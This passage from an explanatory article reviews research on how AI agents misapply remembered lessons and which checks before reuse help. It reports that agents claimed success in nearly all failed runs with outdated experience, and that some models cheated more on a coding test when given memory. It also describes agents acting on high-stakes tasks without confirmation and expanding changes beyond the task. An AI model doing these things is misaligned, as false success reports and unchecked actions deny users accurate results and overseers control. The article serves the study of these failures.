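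The form of memory that works best after one kind of change may work badly after another. *MemTransfer* (2026) compared six forms in a simulated warehouse. Summaries gave the steadiest results when the agent started from new places, but they lost more of their benefit than detailed records did when the remembered routes were out of date.

An agent can keep both the rules it writes and the records behind them, but keeping the records is not enough if it simply follows the rules. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps the cases behind an insight can inspect the insight's assumptions when a new task differs. But in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, agents that retrieved both rules and records did worse on average than agents that retrieved only records.

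For the staging accident, the agent could keep a short note, "check what depends on data before deleting it", and use it mainly to find the full record. Before deciding whether to run the script, it would read that record for the command that ran, the label's wording and the services that lost their data. Rewriting guidance for each task may not improve results. When Kim and colleagues had a model adapt the retrieved insights to the current task before the agent began, average success on three benchmarks was 60.8%, compared with 63.0% when the agent received the insights unchanged. They suggest that, at the start of a long task, it is hard to predict what the agent will need to know later.

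## How do AI agents misapply lessons that were once right?

A lesson can also become wrong after the agent writes it. Once the engineers separate the staging database from the live one, the agent might note that "staging is safe to wipe". That note becomes dangerous if someone later connects a live service to the staging database. The agent can find out only by checking the database again, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents rarely make such checks.

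### Copying old results

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that retrieve records of similar past tasks and use them as worked examples. One writes code to answer doctors' questions about health records, one plans a path for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. The researchers call this experience-following.

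Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. In a second, more direct test, the researchers gave the driving agent the same past examples but replaced its own recorded paths with the correct ones. Early on, the agent did better with the correct paths under every policy for storing records, so its own records had been passing on errors. When the agent stored every result, the gap between the two versions widened over time, because the one using its own records copied flawed paths, stored the results and copied those in turn.

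The policy for storing results made a large difference to success:

| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it keeps its starting examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

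Even a record that passed the strictest check could be a bad example for later tasks that looked similar. Also deleting records whose past uses had mostly gone badly raised success to 42.7% on health records and 67.7% on network attacks. This worked only with a reliable judge of which uses had gone badly. With a language model as the judge, the same policy cut success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, now an old model.

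### When a tool changes without notice

*Experience Rot* measures the harm done by copying a correct record after it goes out of date. The researchers built a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. In two of the three groups, an agent first completes a task on one version, then receives a second task of the same kind. Only successful attempts at the first task count. Agents with valid experience do the second task on the same version, and agents with out-of-date experience do it on the other version. Agents in the third group have no experience and do only the second task.

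In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests", and the agent's tool definition showed the new name. When asked to schedule a security review with Grace and Erin, the agent still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

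Other changes kept a number's range but altered its meaning, for example by making 4 the highest priority instead of 1. Real services can be inconsistent in this way too. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

These are the average success rates on the second task for six models, none of them among the strongest available in late 2026:

| What the agent can look up | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
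|---|---|---|---|
| A number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| A number's meaning, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| The new field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The new field or value, in the tool definition too | 100% | 100% | 49% |

The first row shows that experience can help or hurt, but it isn't the best evidence of poor judgement. In those tests, the first request told the agent what the numbers meant, and the second did not. Agents without experience had to guess, and they were right every time when January was month 1 but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with experience used the meaning they knew, which was reasonable because nothing they could look up contradicted it. Their mistake was not checking what the service had stored. The mistakes in the last row are harder to excuse because the tool definition included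 the correct field or value.

The agents rarely reported these failures. With complete documentation, the agent said the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience. With incomplete documentation, it did so in 92% of such runs. An agent that treats a failed run as a success has no reason to write a new lesson.

### Why experienced agents stopped checking

Agents without experience always searched the documentation before their first change when it was the only place that listed the fields. They did so in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning. Agents with experience searched first in at most 6% of runs, whether their experience was valid or out of date. They referred to the earlier task in their written reasoning in 24% of runs with valid experience and 25% with out-of-date experience. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from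 the tool definition but used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

More practice made the problem worse. Among runs with out-of-date experience, 46% succeeded after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The behaviour resembles the Einstellung effect in people, though the researchers don't claim that the two have the same cause.

Agents that used the old form usually recovered if they checked the stored result. In the tests where the definition listed the current fields or a number's meaning had changed, 97 runs used the old form and then read back what the service had stored, and 94 of them succeeded. Another 184 used the old form without reading back, and 183 of them failed. Qwen3.8-Flash always read back and succeeded every time in these tests, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5% of runs.

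The size of the loss depended on where the agent kept its experience. On second tasks that were nearly impossible without information from the first, out-of-date experience lowered success rates by 53 percentage points when the first task was still in the conversation, 30 when the agent had saved a skill, 27 with a memory file and 20 with retrieved notes. Agents with notes consulted the documentation more often, but the study didn't test why.

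### What brought the checking back

The researchers then tried several remedies, some of which use the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. With complete documentation and out-of-date experience in the conversation, the results were:

| Remedy | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| System prompt tells the agent to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
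| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 |
| Documentation placed in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| Service returns what it has stored | 79% | 4.6 |
| System prompt tells the agent to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |
| User's request tells the agent to read the documentation first | 99% | 3.7 |
| Documentation placed in the user's request | 99% | 2.9 |

The standing instruction to read the documentation did harm. Agents followed it in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of second tasks, perhaps because they treated one reading as enough. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash decided not to search again, reasoning, "I already know the format from the previous search".

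Reading the documentation helps only if it contains the answer. When the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, telling agents in the request to read it made all of them search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. Telling them to check the stored result raised success to 69%, but they made 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience.

Even when the service returned what it had stored, 77 runs failed. In 59 of them, the agent saw the wrong result and didn't correct it.

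Studies of memory often give agents a history written by researchers instead of letting them do the earlier task, which can hide most of the harm from out-of-date experience. When a hand-written history ended with the agent reading back its result, 88% of runs succeeded after the tool changed, compared with 46% when agents had done the first task themselves. Agents given that history copied the check along with the call, and 84% read back their own result, compared with 30% of agents that had done the first task. When the history left out the check, 58% of runs succeeded. A study that used the history with the check would find that out-of-date experience lowers success by 11 percentage points, while the agent's own out-of-date experience lowers it by 54.

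Copying can also spread good habits. An agent's record of a safe cleanup might be more useful if it included the step where the agent looked up which services used the database.

The services in these tests were small, changed only one detail at a time, and gave no error when a request was out of date. An error message would have given the agents a reason to doubt their experience. The agents also ran in very simple software, and a system with its own checks could do better.

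### Old fixes in a changing code base

*MemDev-Bench* tests AI agents' memory on real software projects. The coding agent Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through earlier tasks from a project in order while one of five memory systems recorded its experience. It then attempted a later task from the same project. The histories of earlier tasks were up to 35 tasks long, and some mixed unrelated tasks with related ones.

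On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, memory systems raised success from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, success was 94.0% without memory. With memory, success averaged 94.9% when the history contained only related tasks and 93.5% when it also contained unrelated ones. The researchers also tried 29 other memory systems, once each, on 150 tasks. Twenty-two beat the 47.8% average without memory, and the best reached 52.7%.

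To separate gains from losses, the study ran each task three times with memory and three times without. If *k* runs without memory and *m* runs with it succeed, then

rescue = (3 − *k*) × *m* / 9 and harm = *k* × (3 − *m*) / 9,

averaged over all tasks. Rescue is the share of pairs of runs in which only the run with memory succeeds, and harm is the share in which only the run without it does. On the 133 harder tasks, rescue was between 9.9% and 13.2%, and harm was between 4.8% and 9.9%.

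Chance accounts for part of both figures. If an agent solves a task half the time whether or not it has memory, the expected rescue and harm rates are both 25%. The difference between them is still meaningful because it equals the change in the success rate.

The researchers therefore also read failed runs on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They blamed memory only if it had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit, and found 115 such failures. If they inspected every run on those tasks, that is about 3% of 3,420 runs. The failures fell into four overlapping types, illustrated here with invented examples:

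| Type | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | Reuses a solution whose assumptions don't fit the task | Deletes data because a backup exists, although the company has stopped making backups |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong component or stage | Adds a safety check to the cleanup script when an expiry rule is deleting the files |
| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution beyond what the task needs | Changes the deletion rules for every bucket when asked to protect one |
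| Failure to revise | Keeps following a memory despite conflicting evidence | Treats staging as disposable after seeing customers' requests in its logs |

Misapplied transfer was the most common type of error with every kind of history, especially when unrelated tasks were mixed in. It often happened after the agent had found the right files, so the difficult part was adapting the old solution. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent when the history contained only related tasks. Even if a memory system retrieved only relevant experience, then, the agent would still need to check the assumptions behind it. Scope expansion was about equally frequent with all three kinds of history. Failure to revise was the rarest type, but it occurred most often with the longest histories.

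### Lessons from other kinds of programming

Kim and colleagues found that general insights from other kinds of programming raised average success on six benchmarks by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 2.6 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder. Larger collections of memories, drawn from more kinds of task, generally helped more.

Agents could also benefit from another model's memories. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5 mini solved 51.5% of tasks per attempt without memories, 51.8% with memories from DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with memories from Qwen3-Coder and 54.3% with its own.

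The six-benchmark scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. That can hide some of the harm, since a memory that ruins two of the three attempts doesn't lower the score.

Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memories but failed with them, and describe three main causes. Sometimes a memory looked similar to the new task but had a different structure, which led the agent to wrong assumptions. Sometimes the agent applied a good practice where it didn't belong, as when it used a routine for writing files in R on a C++ task. And sometimes the agent reused a remembered way of testing that gave it false confidence, because the test was too superficial to show whether the new solution met its requirements.

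This third cause limits what checking can achieve. In *Experience Rot*, reading back worked well because the agent could compare the stored event directly with the user's request. But a remembered test may cover only what mattered in the old task. After the staging accident, for example, an agent might learn to check whether a database has live users. That check would miss an archive that nobody uses but the company must keep by law.

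### Preferences outside their proper place

A memory can also be true but irrelevant to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models personal facts about a user before a professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. A model influenced by the reading habit may set the tool's "validation_mode" to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

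The MemDrift benchmark has 105 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Its personal memories show traits such as impatience or thrift, but none is relevant to the task. The benchmark measures the share of critical settings that each model changes to a worse value. Across eight models, the average was between 38% and 83% with these memories, and between 5% and 12% with neutral ones.

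The researchers revised each scenario several times to make the effect as large as possible, so these rates indicate how badly models can fail rather than how often they do. Some of the effect came from words that the memories shared with the task, such as "quick". When the researchers tested two models with memories from other scenarios that shared no such words, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

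The problem persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference. "The user hates waiting in restaurants" might become "the user prefers speed", which no longer shows that the preference was about restaurants. The staging note would lose its condition in the same way if a summary shortened "safe to wipe while no live service uses it" to "safe to wipe".

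Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral memories. A separate model that filtered memories before the task removed every misleading one in MemDrift. On 50 harder cases, however, it let through 10% of irrelevant memories and removed 39% of relevant ones, so it could prevent false analogies only by missing some valid ones. In one of these cases, the memory that a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to planning meals because it implies that the user is vegetarian.

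*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a case even closer to the staging accident. A user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking first. The request was harmless in its original setting, and nobody was trying to mislead the agent. The paper used scenarios designed to look for harm and tested mostly one family of models. On ImpossibleBench, a test of whether coding agents cheat, the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory than without it, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

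### Memories as instructions

In most of these failures, the agent treated what it remembered as an instruction to follow instead of as evidence to compare with the current case. Dabas and colleagues found direct support for this inside one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Reading irrelevant personal memories shifted the model's activations in the same direction as a developer's explicit instruction to favour speed, low cost or some other trait. When the researchers pushed the activations the opposite way, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. Other models may work differently.

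Agents also sometimes ignore memories that are still valid. In the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories contained the correct, current value in 55 runs, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Making agents less willing to use their memories would prevent some errors caused by outdated memories, but it would probably also make them ignore valid ones more often.

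## Which checks before reuse help?

Testing each lesson against the current case is better than making an agent distrust all its memories. An agent can do this by reading back what a service has stored, but only after acting, which is too late if the action was a deletion. Several systems from 2026 test the lesson before the agent acts, using information stored with the lesson.

### Storing when a lesson applies

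The simplest information to keep is a statement of when the lesson applies. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), each lesson has a title, advice, up to three pieces of evidence from past runs, a confidence rating and an "applicability" field. The field names a stage of the task and something the agent can observe at that stage. A version of the staging lesson might be:

- Applicability: planning, when about to delete data
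- Advice: find out which live services use the data, whatever its label
- Evidence: a cleanup of a database labelled "staging" deleted customer records
- Confidence: medium

A lesson can have a high rating only if several independent runs clearly support it, so a lesson from a single accident can be rated medium at most. The lower rating shouldn't make the agent less careful, because the loss was so large.

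The method, called dual-polarity memory, keeps two lists of lessons, one from steps that worked and one from steps that failed. The same run can produce both kinds. Each list holds up to ten lessons, and a language model revises the lists after every 20 tasks. The agent sees both lists in full and is told to use a lesson when it can observe that lesson's trigger.

The researchers tested this with GPT-5.5 on 720 requests that required finding the right tools in a large collection and using them correctly:

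| Lessons kept | Needed tools found | Correct tool calls | Turns per task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures mainly helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, and lessons from successes made it more efficient. The differences in correct answers between the three kinds of memory could be due to chance. Keeping both kinds of lessons more than doubled the price-weighted number of tokens per task.

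Lessons also carried over between two users whose tasks were mostly different. Another user's lessons, left unchanged, raised the share of correct answers from 72% to 75%, and letting the agent keep revising them raised it to 78.5%. For a third user, lessons about finding tools raised the share from 56.7% to 64.4%, and lessons about every stage raised it to 69.4%.

None of these experiments removed the applicability field, so they don't show how much it contributed. A trigger also specifies only when to consider a lesson, not what would make the lesson wrong. One of the paper's lessons is not to verify a file operation after the tool has confirmed success. Agents can easily observe that trigger, but it is also present when the confirmation is misleading, as when a calendar service accepted an event but dropped its participants.

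Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiExp*, tested the condition itself, using simulated household robots. Each of their lessons covers one subgoal, such as picking up a hammer, and states what must be true beforehand and what result to look for afterwards. The agent keeps a list of facts it has observed. It uses a lesson only if those facts support the conditions and it hasn't already achieved the result. On 300 held-out tasks, the success rates were:

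| How the agent used lessons | Success |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 50.0% |
| Most similar lesson, no checks | 58.3% |
| Checked the result afterwards | 56.7% |
| Checked the conditions beforehand | 64.3% |
| Checked both | 68.0% |

The agent solved 18 more tasks when it checked the conditions than when it used similarity alone. It attempted each task only once, so chance may explain part of the gain. Checking results helped only when the agent also checked conditions, probably because the result of one step is often a condition of the next. With both checks, the agent solved 62 tasks that it had failed without lessons, but it still failed 8 that it had solved without them.

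Triggers can matter even more for warnings. The robot agent in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) recalls safety lessons based on the state of its surroundings and what it intends to do. Replacing these triggers with similarity search reduced its "safe success" rate from 48.7% to 24.0%.

An agent also needs a rule for conditions it can't yet judge. Gu and colleagues' agent sets a lesson aside unless the facts support its conditions. This is sensible for advice on picking up a hammer but dangerous for a warning, because an agent that didn't yet know whether live services used a database would drop the staging lesson. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a system for storing experts' working methods, marks whether a lesson applies as true, false or unknown, and discards the lesson only if the answer is false. The agent then asks only for facts that could change its next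 decision, and checks again just before acting in case something has changed. This suits warnings better, though it is a design choice, not an experimental finding.

### Going back to the original run

The stated condition can be wrong, and the agent can't discover this from the lesson alone. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed. In 70 of these cases the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was sound but applied outside its scope. In another 45 the agent misused a suitable lesson, and in 28 it overlooked a better one.

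In one household task, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. According to a stored rule, such a task was complete once the object was beside the lit lamp, even if the agent wasn't holding it. The agent switched on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and stopped, so it failed the task. The rule contradicted one of the runs it was based on, in which a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up.

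WikiTrace, a memory system by Lee and colleagues, links each lesson to the full log of the original run and a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons, each of which states when it applies. It is instructed to open the original run if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to look again whenever an action fails.

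With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average score on eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On tasks the agent usually solved without memory, the links cut failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. The links made each task 17% more expensive. With GLM-5.3-flash, they raised the average on three of the sets from 90.9 to 92.7.

Both versions included the conditions, so the links helped beyond what the conditions did. But the version with links also told the agent to check lessons, and some of the benefit may come from being told to doubt them. In three text-based environments, this version did better even in runs where the agent never opened a past record, and the agent reported using 19–28% fewer lessons in those runs.

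In the same environments, the agent opened past records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. It beat the version without links by 10.4 points when it opened them because of a problem, such as a blocked action, and by 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. These results are less encouraging for irreversible mistakes, because an agent about to wipe a live database may not hit a problem that prompts it to check past records.

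Links may be especially useful for lessons from failures. On Minecraft crafting and simulated science experiments, lessons from failed runs alone gave better scores than lessons from successes alone, and both together gave the best. (Zhao and colleagues found successes more useful, but on different tasks.) Lessons from failed runs also did more harm. Among tasks the agent usually solved, they made it fail 9.3% of the crafting tasks and 9.4% of the science tasks without links, and 7.1% and 8.9% with links.

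In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent with links to past runs opened a successful one, saw that the method worked and used it. The agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

### Updating old actions

Sometimes a past run is relevant but its commands are out of date. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* tests a remedy called MATE on 134 simulated household tasks. For each task, a search fetched ten successful past runs that used an older form of the simulator's commands. Agents that copied those runs often failed.

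MATE first removes the old instructions from the retrieved runs. It then extracts each action, along with what the agent observed before and after it, and replaces outdated commands using a fixed table. Finally, it shortens the result to fit a limit. It needs no extra calls to a language model.

The success rates for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 were:

| What the agent received | 14B model | 72B model | Average tokens |
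|---|---|---|---|
| No past runs | 72.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Raw past runs | 20.1% | 69.4% | 15,401 |
| Raw past runs, shortened | 23.1% | 80.6% | 2,004 |
| Past runs with commands updated | 82.1% | 88.1% | 15,342 |
| List of updated actions only | 79.1% | 91.8% | 290 |
| MATE | 81.3% | 93.3% | 1,617 |

Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines but accounted for most of the recovery. Without that step, MATE's success rate with the smaller model fell to 51.5%. Shortening the raw runs helped the smaller model very little, so length wasn't its main problem. A bare list of updated actions did about as well as MATE, so the extra observations made no clear difference either. MATE's gain over using no past runs was statistically significant only for the larger model.

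Raw records did as well as MATE or better when their commands were still current. With newly collected runs of the household tasks, the smaller model succeeded 79.9% of the time with raw records and 76.9% with MATE. On simulated science experiments, the figures were 38.3% and 36.9%. For planning trips, where one choice limits many others, the larger model produced acceptable plans up to 11.3% of the time with raw records, 6.4% with MATE and 0.3% with neither. Shortening a record can remove the connections between decisions that a long plan needs.

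MATE needs someone to supply the table of old and new commands, and it leaves commands that aren't in the table unchanged. It also doesn't check whether an action is appropriate. Given a record of the staging accident, it would update the syntax of the command that wiped the database and leave the agent to decide whether to run it.

### Reusing a method without its conclusion

Some parts of a past run carry over more safely than others. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) describes a financial task that explicitly asked for mid-year discounting, which treats each year's cash as arriving halfway through the year. The agent's memory of an earlier task described a full-year method as approved by the user. The agent calculated the result both ways but reported the full-year figure. Agents without the approved solution in memory passed the same task. In other tasks, agents learned from a corrected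 run to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, a habit that was still useful when the decision had to be different.

*CORTEX* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) describes a system built on the distinction between "patterns" and "strategies". A pattern is a past conclusion stored with the facts that determined it, and it justifies the same conclusion in a new case only if those facts match. A strategy is a way of working that can guide the agent in a new case but can't justify an answer.

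In one example, a service is open to people aged 50 or over, and a new version of the rule lowers the age to 45. The system works out that a 47-year-old has become eligible, and it can reuse that conclusion for someone aged 48. If a third version raises the age to 49, the conclusion no longer holds, but the strategy of comparing the old and new versions using the same facts about the person is still sound.

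CORTEX reuses a conclusion only if the rules and tool versions are the same, the date falls within the period the conclusion covers, and every deciding fact has the same value. A fact that was unknown before must still be unknown for the same reason. This is close to Davies and Russell's determination rule, with an expiry date added. When the match fails, the system can adapt the old reasoning and check each affected step, solve the problem afresh, or refer it to a person. Even when the match is perfect, the agent must check the current conditions and its permission to act before repeating an action.

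On this account, "staging is safe to wipe" is a pattern that stops being true as soon as someone connects a live service. "Find out what uses the data before deleting it" is a strategy, so the agent can also use it in case B.

Keerthana and Gupta tested the system on 1,000 invented people, using eight groups of rules about health recommendations and insurance coverage. An ordinary program applied the rules. All 1,000 answers were right, but the answer key relied on the same interpretation of the rules as the program. Without the check for expired rules, only 808 were right. Reusing conclusions cut the number of rule evaluations by more than half but didn't make the system faster, because looking up and verifying old cases took as much time as reuse saved.

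The evidence on strategies is weaker. When the researchers withheld a group of rules from memory, the system still got every answer right by applying those rules from scratch, but a version with no memory also got every answer right and did less work. The only test of language models was a pilot with four cases, all of which they solved with or without stored experience. Adapting old reasoning remains untested.

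### A procedure for the staging cases

An agent can combine these checks in a short procedure when a past failure comes to mind:

1. Name the old cause, using the record of the failure as well as the note. (Partly tested)
2. Look for each part of that cause in the current case, and mark it present, absent or unknown. (Tested in a similar form)
3. List the differences between the two cases. (Mostly inferred)
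4. Ask whether each difference touches the cause. A difference that was already true at the time of the failure is no reason to set the lesson aside. (Inferred)
5. If still unsure, make a cheap check before acting. (Tested in a similar form)

In the two staging cases, the steps go as follows:

| Step | Case A: cleanup script on staging | Case B: expiry rule on the "test" bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Old cause | The agent trusted a label and deleted data that live services needed | The same |
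| Is it present? | The script deletes data, but engineers have confirmed that live services don't use it | The rule deletes data, and only the name suggests that it is disposable |
| Differences | The databases are now separate | A bucket, a rule and a new label; only older files are deleted |
| Do they touch the cause? | Yes, the separation removes it and is new since the accident | Only the age limit might, if live services don't read older files |
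| Cheap check | List the database's current connections | Search the access logs for reads of older files |
| Decision | Run the script if no live service is connected | Don't set the rule if live services read those files |

In case B, the agent has to consider what the logs cover. If they go back only a month, they may not show a service that reads old files once a year for a report. When no adequate check is available, the agent has to compare the likely losses instead.

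The procedure can't start in case B unless something, such as the trigger "about to delete data", reminds the agent of the accident.

Gu and colleagues' results are the best evidence for the second step. Their lessons included warnings about actions that had failed under certain conditions, but they didn't separately measure how much checking the conditions helped with those warnings. For the first step, Lee and colleagues showed that going back to the original run can correct a bad lesson, but their agents didn't have to name the cause as a separate task.

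Several kinds of evidence support checks that take little effort. Reading back results worked well when a service had changed. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent that operates a computer solved 3 fewer tasks out of 50 when the researchers stopped it from probing before acting, though they ran this test only once.

An agent can also check a lesson before it enters memory. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave a second agent read-only access to the environment so that it could test a proposed lesson's claims, scope and preconditions. On questions about a database whose structure changed without notice, the success rate was 39% without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with checked memory. The difference between ordinary and checked memory is well within the variation between runs. The checks also lowered the cost of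 answering the questions from $1.99 to $1.68, but these figures leave out the cost of the checks. A lesson that passes the checks can still go out of date.

The evidence that listing differences helps is indirect. WikiTrace instructs the agent to name what differs before using a past run, but didn't test that instruction separately. Zhu and colleagues added warnings about opposite procedures, which raised the score on household tasks from 89.5 to 98.6, but the system supplied the difference and the agent only had to heed it.

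The fourth step uses the legal and causal accounts of relevance, and it is where an agent is most likely to make a mistake. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 could list every difference between two legal cases but often misjudged which ones mattered. An agent trying to finish its task could also search the list for an excuse to ignore the lesson, so it should presume that the lesson applies until a difference passes the test.

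## Can the judgement be trained?

Presuming that a lesson applies limits the damage from bad judgement but doesn't improve the judgement. Psychologists have had some success improving people's judgement, mostly by having them compare cases. Researchers have recently begun to train language models with similar aims.

### Comparing stories

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to get readers to form a schema, a general description of a type of problem and its solution. They first tried this with a single story, for example by asking for a summary or by stating the principle. Then they used two stories, the fortress story and one about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze all at once. Readers described how the stories were alike and then tried the radiation problem. They solved it more often than people who had read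 only one such story, and those who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve it.

The problem came straight after the stories, and this timing may have suggested a connection. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, therefore tested whether the benefit lasts. In the first of their five experiments, students again tried the problem straight after reading the stories. Of those who had compared two stories, 47% solved it without a hint, against 16% of those who had read the same stories without comparing them. After a hint, the totals rose to 68% and 74%. Comparing had helped students notice that the stories were relevant, but it had not helped them use the stories once they knew this.

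In the later experiments, students did an unrelated task before the problem, and some came back a week later. These are the results for students who compared cases:

| What they compared | Wording of the problem | Delay | Solved without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories | Original | None | 47% |
| Two stories | Original | 30 minutes | 11% |
| Two stories | Original | One week | 7% |
| Two stories | Changed | 30 minutes | 20% |
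| Two stories | Changed | One week | 23% |
| Three cases, with detailed questions | Changed | One week | 74% |

About 10% of people solve the problem without a story, so half an hour of unrelated work eliminated the benefit. A week's delay did little further harm, which suggests that the change of context mattered more than forgetting.

The changed wording included the requirement that the rays reach the tumour "all at once", which the problem shares with the stories. The detailed questions directed students to the goals, obstacles and methods in each case. Students who were asked only how the stories were alike often wrote about details irrelevant to the solution, such as a hero who saved the day.

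An agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it compares the staging accident with the one in which a tool wiped a live database that the agent had named as the "shadow" copy. If it looks for any similarity, it may note only that both accidents involved databases. It would do better to ask what evidence it had in each case that the data was disposable.

The 74% comes from only 23 students, and the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. Catrambone and Holyoak also changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most. And the wording of a real task has seldom been adjusted to match the lesson.

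### Recalling older cases

Comparing cases can also bring back memories from long before the comparison. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, gave 124 management consultants two written negotiations that ended in a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event. A consultant might accept a low fee, for example, in return for a bonus if the client's profits rise. About half of the consultants compared the two negotiations, and the rest studied them one at a time. Everyone then had to think of another example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

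Of the consultants who had compared the negotiations, 70% came up with an example that had the same structure, against 47% of the others. Only 20% of those who had compared them offered an example that was just superficially similar, against 40% of the others. So comparing seems to reduce false analogies as well as missed ones. When pairs of consultants then practised negotiating, 59% of those who had compared cases agreed on a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs.

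People rarely make such comparisons unprompted. Only 17% of the consultants who studied the negotiations one at a time mentioned any link between them, although the two were on consecutive pages. In a later experiment with 50 business students, studying two cases separately was no better than reading one. An agent that collects notes on ten similar accidents may likewise gain little from the last nine unless something prompts it to compare them.

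Examples whose source the researchers could verify had the right structure most often (68%), and those with no stated source had it least often (31%). Some consultants may have invented an example to fit the principle instead of remembering one, but invention would produce the opposite pattern. Gentner and colleagues also found a similar effect when they supplied the earlier cases themselves.

### Same topic or same method?

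Language models also seem to learn more from problems that share a method than from problems that share a topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, had a model generate 2,000 problems, half in probability and half in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. Within each topic, half the problems called for double counting, or counting the same things in two ways. (Adding up how many hands each guest at a party shook gives twice the number of handshakes, because each handshake involves two people.) The other half called for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same while other things change.

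This gave four sets of 500 problems. The researchers trained five small models on one set at a time and tested them on the others. If the test was on probability problems with an invariant, for instance, they compared two kinds of training:

- combinatorics problems with an invariant (same method, different topic)
- probability problems with double counting (same topic, different method)

Each set served once as the same-method training and once as the same-topic training, so the average result couldn't have come from one set being better for teaching.

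Same-method training beat same-topic training for every model and every test set, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, with number theory and geometry as the topics and two different methods, the average advantage was 14.3 points. A search by wording or embeddings would often have picked the less useful same-topic problems, because they looked more like the test problems on every measure.

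Training on the right topic with the wrong method could lower a model's score. Qwen3-4B averaged 32.6% before training, 42.5% after same-method training and 26.3% after same-topic training. It may have learned to try the wrong method on familiar-looking problems, although final answers alone can't show this. The other four models solved fewer than 5% of the problems in any set before training. Part of their improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer, but both kinds of training would have taught them that.

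These problems are easier to classify than real ones. Goudarzi and colleagues kept a problem only if three judge models agreed on which method its solutions used, whereas a software accident rarely belongs so clearly to one type.

### Searching by method

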